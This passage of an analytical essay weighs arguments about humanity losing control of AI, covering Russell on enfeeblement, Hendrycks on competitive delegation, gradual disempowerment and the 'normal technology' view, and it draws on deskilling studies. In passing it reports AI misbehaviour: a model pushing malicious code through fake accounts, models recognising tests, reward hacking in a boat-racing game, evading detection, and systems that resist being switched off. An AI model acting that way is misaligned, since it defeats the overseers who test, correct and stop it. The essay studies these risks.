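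The incident also gives Goertzel some support, since the model's flaws appeared while people could still correct them. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Both explanations fit the test results. Developers who train a model until it stops failing a test may have removed the fault or taught the model to recognise the test, and they can't tell which from the score alone. Monitoring models in real use would help, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

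Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case for the safety of new models partly on experience with earlier ones, which it argues makes severe and pervasive hidden faults unlikely. The view that staged deployment filters out bad systems depends on the same kind of inference. The report also argues from how Anthropic trained and assessed the new models. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to Bostrom's pivot point, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

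Even a real improvement in safety can lead to more harm if people respond by delegating more. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi pointed out in April that a more capable model will probably get more important work and less supervision, so the best-behaved model so far can also have the most dangerous failures. If a model fails a tenth as often as its predecessor but people give it work where each failure does 20 times as much damage, the expected damage doubles.

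Bostrom's story fits 2026 less well in how it portrays critics. The critic in his story is isolated and her predictions have failed, whereas some of today's warnings come from inside the companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, in which staff warn that their employers' strongest models are too dangerous to release. Companies have also not always become more confident after accidents. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. It still released the model, with extra safeguards for the general public and fewer for organisations it had vetted.

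## Russell's argument from convenience and lost skills

Bostrom's argument depends on an AI that behaves well only while it has to. Stuart Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, thinks people could also lose control of machines that do exactly what they are asked. He calls the danger enfeeblement, meaning that people lose skills and understanding when they leave tasks to machines. He makes the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in interviews from 2020.

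Each generation has to learn from the last how to run a civilisation. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this. That is around ten years for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He told the Carnegie Council in early 2020 that people had to do this because civilisation would otherwise collapse within a generation, but that they would no longer have to once machines have all the skills needed to run it.

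Societies also reward learning with grades, honours and Nobel prizes. Russell thinks they do this mostly because they need competent people, so the rewards could decline quickly once that need is gone. He doesn't expect natural curiosity to replace these rewards, and points out that children who grow up in the wild don't write poetry or wonder about physics. This is weak evidence, since such children also lack language and company, but he only needs it to show that curiosity depends on upbringing.

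Suppose machines have run a country's electricity grid for 40 years, and the last engineers who knew how to run it have died. The government can still order the machines off, but nobody could then restore power. The loss need not be permanent, because the country could train new engineers, perhaps with the machines as teachers. But this would take years, and voters would have to be willing to pay for a skill with no obvious use. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview raises a worse possibility, that children who never have to do anything may not grow up informed enough to know what they want the machines to do.

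Russell often refers to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms and a machine meets all their needs. Nobody understands the whole machine. When it begins to fail, people complain, then get used to the faults, and they die when it stops. In the interview, Russell is more interested in how they lived before the breakdown. None of them has a useful job, and the most useful thing they can think of doing is listening to lectures. He considers this a disaster in its own right and mentions it alongside nuclear war and the ruin of the biosphere. Someone who finds that life appealing could disagree with him and still worry about the breakdown.

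Russell's version assumes less about people's motives than the others do. Hendrycks also warns of enfeeblement, but he attributes it to competition, while the enfeeblement Russell describes could happen under a world government with no rivals. The machines don't have to misbehave, and nobody has to decide to hand over control. A father lets a machine do his daughter's homework, a college drops a course that few students take, and a power company doesn't replace an engineer who retires. Even a system that any competent engineer could understand at first becomes opaque when no competent engineers are left.

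The argument assumes that machines become good at nearly everything a society needs. If they could do only half of it, people would still have to learn the other half.

### Why deferential machines would not be enough

Russell is better known for a technical proposal. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Like Wiener, he expects designers to leave out something people care about, so that a capable machine pursues the wrong thing. Russell would instead build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. It would ask permission before doing anything people might object to, and it would let people switch it off.

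This might also prevent enfeeblement, but Russell doubts that people would put up with it. People don't want to become helpless in the long run, so a machine that acted on their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, like a parent who tells a child to tie his own shoelaces. But Russell told the Carnegie Council that people are short-sighted and will always ask the machine to tie the laces, and that they may design out its ability to stand back. A firm that sold such an assistant would presumably lose customers to a firm whose assistant just did the job.

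Learning preferences from behaviour makes it harder for a machine to recognise that people want to keep their skills. If a man has an assistant write all his letters for ten years, his behaviour is strong evidence that he wants letters written, but very weak evidence that he wants to be able to write them himself. The machine might do better by asking him what he would like to be able to do at 60. But people who grew up without independence may not want any, and a machine that serves their preferences would then have no reason to encourage it. Being able to switch the machine off is also of little use to people who can't manage without it.

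Even if the restraint worked, machines would then be raising humanity, and Russell isn't sure people should want that either.

Russell therefore thinks the remedy has to be cultural. People would have to keep valuing knowledge and independence after they no longer needed them. He doesn't say in detail how to bring this about, and his own explanation of why people value learning makes it look difficult. If they value it mainly because it is useful, telling them to value it for its own sake may not achieve much. Chess is a more hopeful case, since people still study it long after computers became unbeatable. But only a small minority study it seriously, and a society might need a larger share of its people to understand systems such as its power stations.

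Russell's main public message seems unchanged. In August 2026, Air Mail wrote that he had been arguing since the 1990s that a fairly simple change of approach would make AI much less dangerous.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

No one has tested Russell's claim directly, because no generation has yet grown up alongside machines that can do everything. But researchers have measured whether people get worse at particular tasks after a machine starts helping them.

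The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

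Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

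With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. The AI therefore seemed to help when compared with unaided examinations from the same months, but not when compared with the doctors' work before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

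This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The most obvious candidate is workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. More of the patients in the second period were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Zhou adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can matter a great deal. The study also had no comparison group of clinics that stayed without AI,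 which would have helped to separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how much harm the change did. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely rose, from 0.062 to 0.063, but these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. A Norwegian trial gives this some support. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For less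 experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and after adjustment the last figure was no different from the first.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial would probably have found little loss among the experienced doctors anyway, because the AI didn't help them and they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were also gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. And a doctor who had begun to overlook very small growths would have scored as well as before.

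In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. A lapse of attention that ends when doctors stop using the machine would be bad for some patients, but it is much less serious than the dependence Forster describes. Russell's argument depends much more on people never learning the skill.

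### Learning with the answer to hand

Experiments on learners have had mixed results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software developers write code with a library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. In a quiz shortly afterwards, without AI, this group averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for those who had worked by hand. The AI group had not completed the coding significantly faster either.

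Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The advantage lasted among those who used the AI as a tutor but faded among the few who had it write for them. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked the AI for explanations scored far better than those who left the work to it. Participants in both experiments chose how to use the AI, so these differences may reflect how keen they were to learn rather than how they used it.

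Russell's concern is closer to what people choose when they have no reason to learn. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems online. Some people also had an AI that already had the answers, which was then taken away without warning. In the better-controlled of the fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, against 77 per cent for the rest. The 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers did worst. They solved 65 per cent and gave up on more problems than people who had never had the AI.

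Liu and colleagues told their participants that pay didn't depend on getting the problems right, whereas Contractor and Reyes told their students that pay did depend on performance. Only 9 per cent of the AI users in the second experiment just had the AI do the work, and another 27 per cent did so some of the time. This comparison proves little because the experiments differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with Russell's claim that people make the effort to learn when they have a reason to.

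*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on maths problems, suggests the same thing happens outside the laboratory. It compares problems that AI can easily answer with problems it can't. After ChatGPT came out, students' performance on the AI-answerable problems, relative to the others, fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones.

These effects were all measured over short periods or on narrow tasks. Fan (2026) reviews the evidence in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and concludes that it can't show whether AI is eroding skills across a population, because the controlled studies are small and the large records of AI use don't measure what people can do without AI.

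### Which skills people need to keep

People have given up many skills without losing control of anything. Few adults can do long division quickly, and many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map. The pocket calculator did not cause enfeeblement, and society is probably better off for giving up these skills because people spent the time they saved on other things.

But a calculator's user still decides what to add up, and can usually tell if the answer is wildly wrong. A driver using satellite navigation can see whether he has arrived. Fan notes that education coped with earlier machines by moving on to harder work they couldn't do, and that students now hand much of that work to AI as well. There may be no harder work left to move on to.

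To oversee a machine, people must be able to recognise a bad result and know what a good one would be, but they don't always need to be able to do the job themselves. The dispatcher in the earlier example can check a delivery route that he could never have found himself. But an endoscopist needs the same skill to spot a growth the AI has missed as to find one without the AI.

Programming seems to fall somewhere between these. In its account of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, Anthropic expects that remembering a language's exact syntax will matter less, and that people will still need to read code and find its faults. The developers who had used AI fell furthest behind on finding faults. Those without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them, and Anthropic guesses that this is how they learned. If so, a company can't train people to supervise code without also teaching them to write it,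 and it would have to let juniors do some work by hand that a machine could do faster.

Schools could do something similar with the machine itself. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which an ordinary AI tutor raised their practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. This is more or less Russell's machine that won't tie shoelaces, and it seems to have worked. But a school chose it for the students, and an adult at home can open a different assistant.

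Aviation preserves manual flying skills by requiring practice. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, but American rules still require airline pilots to train in simulators to fly by hand, including at low speed and when recovering from a stall. The requirement applies equally to every airline and covers only the people who may have to take over, which costs far less than teaching every passenger to fly.

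Unaided work may not be enough to maintain skills without the training and the tests. After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate on those examinations fell. Pilots in a simulator face emergencies chosen in advance, and an instructor tells them when they make mistakes. But a doctor who misses an adenoma while working without AI may not find out for years, if at all.

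## Hendrycks's argument that competition rewards delegation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, expects firms that keep people in charge of decisions to lose business to firms that don't, even if every manager involved would rather keep people in charge. He is concerned with cases where no rule protects human skills and human checks. American airlines, by contrast, all have to pay for simulator training, so none can undercut the others by dropping it.

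### How a firm stops checking

Hendrycks tells a story in which people at a company first check an AI system's work carefully. After they find nothing to correct for months or years, the company drops the checks to save money. Its instructions also become vaguer. A marketing department that used to describe each advertisement in detail finds that it can ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. A system with such an open-ended task needs the means to carry it out, so the company may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire staff. Companies and countries that resist delegating in this way lose out to those that accept it.

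Each step makes later mistakes harder to notice. A company that dismisses its reviewers no longer finds the errors only they would have caught, so its record looks at least as clean as before. Vague instructions also leave little to check the result against. A manager who specifies the audience, budget and wording of an advertisement can see whether the system complied, but if she asks it to "find new ways to make money", Hendrycks's example, she may see only that money came in.

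The researchers in Bostrom's story also relaxed as the safety record grew. Hendrycks adds that even more cautious people can't hold out against competition. A manager who has read Bostrom and distrusts the record still has to pay her reviewers, while a competitor who works without reviewers avoids that expense.

### Variation, retention and fitness

Hendrycks thinks this is literally natural selection. He relies on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which requires genes or living things. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others because of their differences (differential fitness).

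AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Firms adapt them to different jobs and set different limits on them. Developers build new models from old ones and copy their rivals' successful designs, which counts as retention even though nothing reproduces. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and switched to a browser that shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Finally, customers buy more of the cheaper or more accurate systems.

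The same reasoning applies to the firms that use AI. Suppose that firms that delegate have half of an industry's business and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the others stay the same size. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes under selection. If no firm changes its practice, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is 1 for a firm that delegates and 0 for one that doesn't, *w* is the factor by which a firm grows in a year, and a bar marks an average weighted by size. The covariance here is 0.025 and the average growth factor is 1.05, so the delegating firms' share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in the first year. It reaches 72 per cent after 10 years and 95 per cent after 30, although no manager has changed her mind about anything.

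With a growth advantage of only 1 per cent a year, the share would be 52.5 per cent after 10 years. An industry can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and still change very slowly. Hendrycks accepts that the conditions do not determine how strong selection will be. He expects it to be strong because AI systems change quickly, there will probably be many different ones, and companies and countries compete hard. But he also points out that musical genres and car designs meet the conditions, so most of the argument depends on how big an advantage delegation gives.

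### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Hendrycks cites historical evidence that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and searched more than 200 million moves a second. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. After two hours it began beating typical human players, and soon it could easily have beaten Deep Blue. The same method also worked for Go, which Deep Blue could not play. But because AlphaZero had taught itself to judge positions, engineers could not look up its reasons as they could with Deep Blue.

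According to Hendrycks, researchers used to write rules for their programs, later chose only which features of the data a program should consider, and then let programs find the features themselves. He says people gave up this control voluntarily because they were competing to build the most impressive models.

This history supports his claim that people will accept opacity in return for performance, but chess is an easy case because an inexplicable move hurts nobody and everyone can see who won. Deep Blue was also less transparent than Hendrycks suggests. A person looking at one move a second would need more than six years to go through one second of its search. Its makers knew its rules but could not work out its moves, and Samuel was in roughly the same position with his draughts program.

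### The race between AI companies

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, find the same pressure among companies that build AI. When Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today". Another Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The company's chatbot threatened users within weeks of the launch.

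The paper also gives older examples. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode when another car hit it from behind. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, neglected maintenance and staff training as its profits fell, and a gas leak there killed thousands in 1984.

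These are good examples of companies neglecting safety under competitive or financial pressure, but only Boeing's involves handing control to a machine. Boeing had added an automatic stabilising system to the aircraft without enough testing or pilot training. The paper also notes that the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters happened when there was little competition, so removing competition would not be enough to make organisations careful.

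Hendrycks argues that the pressure to delegate builds as firms let machines make more of their decisions, because business moves faster and people have less time to review anything. Each firm that delegates therefore makes review harder for the firms that still do it.

### A game between two insurers

A small game shows how this pressure works. Two insurers, Northern and Southern, each choose whether to have staff review their AI system's decisions or to delegate the decisions outright. Their yearly profits, in millions of pounds, are imaginary:

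| | Southern reviews | Southern delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Northern reviews** | 10 each | Northern 4, Southern 14 |
| **Northern delegates** | Northern 14, Southern 4 | 7 each |

Northern does better by delegating, whatever Southern does. If Southern reviews, delegating raises Northern's profit from 10 to 14. If Southern delegates, delegating raises Northern's profit from 4 to 7. Southern is in the same position, so both delegate and earn 7, although both would have earned 10 by reviewing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Northern's board will delegate even if it understands that both firms would be better off reviewing.

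Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 5 million on any insurer that delegates. Delegating then earns 9 against a rival that reviews and 2 against a rival that delegates, while reviewing still earns 10 and 4. Both firms therefore review, so neither pays the fine. Any fine above 4 million would have this effect. But if the fine applies only to Northern, Northern reviews and earns 4 while Southern delegates and earns 14. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can impose the penalty on every competitor, including foreign ones.

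The regulator also has to catch firms that delegate. If inspectors detect only one case in four, the fine has to exceed 16 million to have the same effect. Detection could be difficult, because an insurer that pays someone to click "approve" on every file looks much like one that reviews the files.

Two firms that compete year after year might keep reviewing without a regulator. Suppose each promises to review until the other delegates, and to delegate for ever after that. A firm that breaks the promise earns 14 in the first year and 7 a year after that, instead of 10 every year. Keeping the promise is more profitable if the firm values next year's profit at least 4/7 as much as this year's, and most firms are probably that patient. But the promise would be much harder to keep among 200 firms, and each firm would still have to tell whether its rivals were really reviewing or just rubber-stamping.

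The game is built on the assumption that delegation is profitable. If an insurer's unreviewed system makes expensive mistakes, delegating might earn it 9 instead of 14, so it would have no reason to go first. The game also leaves out customers, who may gain if competition lowers premiums and so cuts both insurers' profits to 7. It can therefore explain why delegation would spread without showing that this would be bad.

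Hendrycks and colleagues propose remedies that would change everyone's incentives at once. They want safety rules that bind all developers, international agreements, and human oversight of important decisions. They also think public control of general-purpose AI may eventually be necessary.

### Selection by buyers

Hendrycks also argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend it. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

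In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen cannot see why Hendrycks draws such extreme conclusions from a verbal argument when biology and economics offer many formal models he could have used. Cowen would want a model to assume that people, at least at first, will keep and recommend the systems that please them, and he doubts that most people want ruthless assistants. He would also want it to include principal-agent contracts, such as one in which an employer who can't watch a worker ties the worker's pay to results. If AI systems shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

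Adding buyers who choose what pleases them doesn't settle whether competition favours honest systems. Suppose an honest system earns its owner 10 a year. A system that cuts corners earns 12, but costs the owner 20 in fines and lost customers in any year it is caught. An owner who cares only about profit will prefer the dishonest system if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent a year. That chance may well be low when systems are opaque.

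Contracts have a similar problem, because employers can reward only the results they can measure. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI rewarded for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. It steered its boat in circles to hit the same three targets repeatedly, set the boat on fire and never finished the race.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a longer objection he made with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet most are friendly, because breeders have chosen friendly dogs for generations and seldom bred those that attack people. Boudry thinks selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. He counts AI systems as domesticated because people still decide which ones to build and release. People mostly want safe and helpful AI, and even hostile governments do not want weapons that attack their makers.

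Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he replies that people mostly choose what keeps them competitive, so it matters little whether we call the selection natural or artificial. This reply seems too quick, because greyhound breeders compete fiercely to produce faster dogs, and greyhounds are still gentle with people.

A better reply is that breeders can select against biting because they can see when a dog bites. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man can act only on "external and visible characters". A company that rejects every system it catches deceiving people may end up with systems that deceive without getting caught. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted its cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. The falling rates of rule-breaking in Anthropic's Siren test therefore don't settle the disagreement between Hendrycks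 and Boudry.

Both men cite aviation. Boudry credits its safety to passengers, who avoid airlines they don't trust, and notes that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am that contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks credits the American regulator, which approves each new aircraft before it enters service, and reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. Both explanations are probably partly right, but passengers can't inspect an engine before they board. Boudry's other example is nuclear power, which he says became safe mainly because the public feared radiation, though he considers the resulting regulations excessive. Regulation driven by public fear looks more like the fine on both insurers than like customers choosing a safer product.

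Boudry agrees that superintelligent AI systems could become dangerous if people let them compete and reproduce freely. His test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. People still decide which models to release, but AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors.

### Delegation to obedient systems

Delegation could spread even if Boudry is right. If an insurer hands its claims to a perfectly obedient system, a rival that pays claims handlers will still lose customers. Delegation may even spread faster if AI systems are tame, because people will trust them with more.

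Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness makes this harder to see. He counts an AI that puts someone out of work as selfish, even if it has no idea what a person is. By that definition, selfish systems will spread wherever people lose their jobs to delegation, but the word is then much less alarming. Boudry doubts a narrower claim, that competition will produce AI that lusts for dominance and resists being switched off. Tests of how models behave are relevant to that claim, but they provide very little evidence about whether insurers will keep their claims handlers.

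### States and culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about delegation from firms to states and culture, without assuming that AI systems seek power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because these institutions depend on people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and firms would have less reason to make what those people want.

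States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives rulers a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and can pay to keep the army and the elite loyal. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an obedient machine would carry it out. States would still adopt AI, because it could make administration cheaper and because their rivals are adopting it. Laws might become too complex for citizens to understand without an AI of their own, and officials might need one AI system to review another's decisions.

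Ideas have also depended on people to spread them, which has limited how harmful a successful idea can be. A sect that starves its members, for example, doesn't last long. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who believed it. The pressure to adopt AI here comes less from profit than from the endless patience and affection a chatbot can offer, which many people can't easily get from anyone else.

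All this makes the regulator in the insurers' game less dependable, because the game assumes that someone outside the competition can impose the fine. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that get rich from AI to spend money influencing governments and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, while governments face competitive pressure of their own. Protecting people can also weaken their position. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they become dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

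The main criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how everyone would lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that even if machines do all the work, people will still own them and collect the profits. This would leave a small number of very powerful owners and officials. They should be able to coordinate, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. Truthful AI advisers could also warn them of what was coming. The notes estimate that, if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want. They add that not handing control to such reliable systems could be a grave mistake.

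One answer is that people can own something without controlling it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors admits to knowing very little about what their own shares are doing, and suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. A critic replies that shareholders still get their money, and that something else would have to go badly wrong for all of them to lose it.

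In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep moving the problem to a part of society they aren't examining. This is partly true of the Alignment Forum notes. Their argument about the economy depends on governments taxing AI earnings, and their argument about culture depends on people's wealth.

The critics seem right that the paper doesn't convincingly explain how the last few owners would lose control. But most people would have lost control of their society whether or not those owners kept it.

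Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out people fighting back. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which the loss of control reinforces itself, but hardly any reactions that would slow it down. Jedlička argues that people respond to a technology according to what they believe about it, and that serious social conflict could break out before the most advanced AI arrives. This is a fair criticism, and it suggests that resistance is likely, though it may not succeed. Public anger would help the two insurers out of their dilemma if it led to a rule binding both, but if it persuaded only Northern to review, Southern would take Northern's customers.

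### Whether safety-minded staff can resist

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that resistance from inside the AI companies can succeed. They point out that OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and changed its structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Employees who cared about safety left to found Anthropic, which then decided it had to sell products too. According to the paper, many people at both companies care about safety, but their values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

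This seems too strong if taken literally. Mills reports that Anthropic refused to let anyone use its existing models for fully autonomous weapons, although armies would presumably pay well to do so. But Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 after raising its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm. The values of the people there seem to affect what the company sells and to whom, without stopping it from competing.

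A delay for the sake of safety would be a harder test of Hendrycks's argument. Holding back a finished model because it deceived users would be weak evidence against him, since customers don't want such a model and the company would have commercial reasons not to release it. A decision to put off training the next model would be better evidence, because no customer could have complained about that model yet.

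Even then, one company's delay might do little to postpone dangerous AI, because its rivals could keep training their own models. The delay could still do some good if the company used the time to make its own systems safer.

Hendrycks's claim is more plausible over longer periods. A rich company can act against its commercial interests for a while, just as Northern could survive a year of earning 4 instead of 7. If his argument is right, a company that does this year after year while its rivals don't will lose ground. It would count against his argument if a company held back long enough to lose customers and still remained among the leaders, or if its rivals decided to hold back as well.

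## The case that markets, regulators and institutions will keep people in control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect firms that drop their checks on AI to regret it. In their "normal technology" essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, "normal" means that people can keep control of AI, as they have of other tools, without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. This is their forecast of the median outcome, and they give no probabilities.

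Hendrycks expects careless firms to win. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that they sometimes do, but think that institutions change too slowly for a sudden handover and that careless firms usually end up suffering for their mistakes.

### How slowly a technology spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often treat as the same thing. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. A review on the legal website Jotwell gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that runs on it (innovation) and law firms taking up the tool in large numbers (diffusion).

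New technologies have taken decades to spread in the past. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam with electricity. Productivity rose substantially only about 40 years after Edison's first power station, when owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

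A slow handover would give people time to notice problems and make rules. But a society can lose control over 40 years as well as over four, and Russell's argument about lost skills requires a generation or two. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar objection. It accepts that diffusion may well be slow, but argues that this is a fact about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting.

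Employment is also a poor measure of control. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. This is strong evidence against Hinton's forecast, but a hospital could hire more radiologists and still have them accept whatever the model outputs.

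### Simple formulas and a failed sepsis model

Better evidence comes from an earlier paper, in which Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their actions or what will happen to them. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a child is at risk of maltreatment and how much a customer is likely to cost an insurer. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old method that multiplies each of a few hand-picked factors by a weight and adds up the results. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the design behind modern chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this, because a model that people can't understand is hard to test for every situation in which it will be used.

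If so, institutions don't accept opacity whenever it brings better performance. But courts and insurers have still delegated some control by letting formulas shape decisions about people's lives, and an official can approve a regression's output without checking it as easily as a neural network's. Institutions may also use simple models for reasons other than safety. If an insurer knows only a few facts about each customer, a complicated model may predict hardly any better than a regression, so the insurer has little to gain from it. The case would be more convincing if institutions had refused an opaque model that clearly performed better.

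The essay's main example of the danger is a model that the hospital software company Epic built to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records, such a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis, because the doctor had already recognised it. But a warning is useful only before the doctor recognises sepsis, when there is no prescription for the model to use. Narayanan and Kapoor say such errors are hard to catch in complex models with an unrestricted choice of inputs, but they expect methods for catching them to improve.

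The failure of Epic's sepsis model gives hospitals good reason to be wary of the next opaque model, but they used this one even though it was opaque. They could discover the fault because patients with sepsis become visibly ill within days, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses claims may not find out for years.

### Making carelessness expensive

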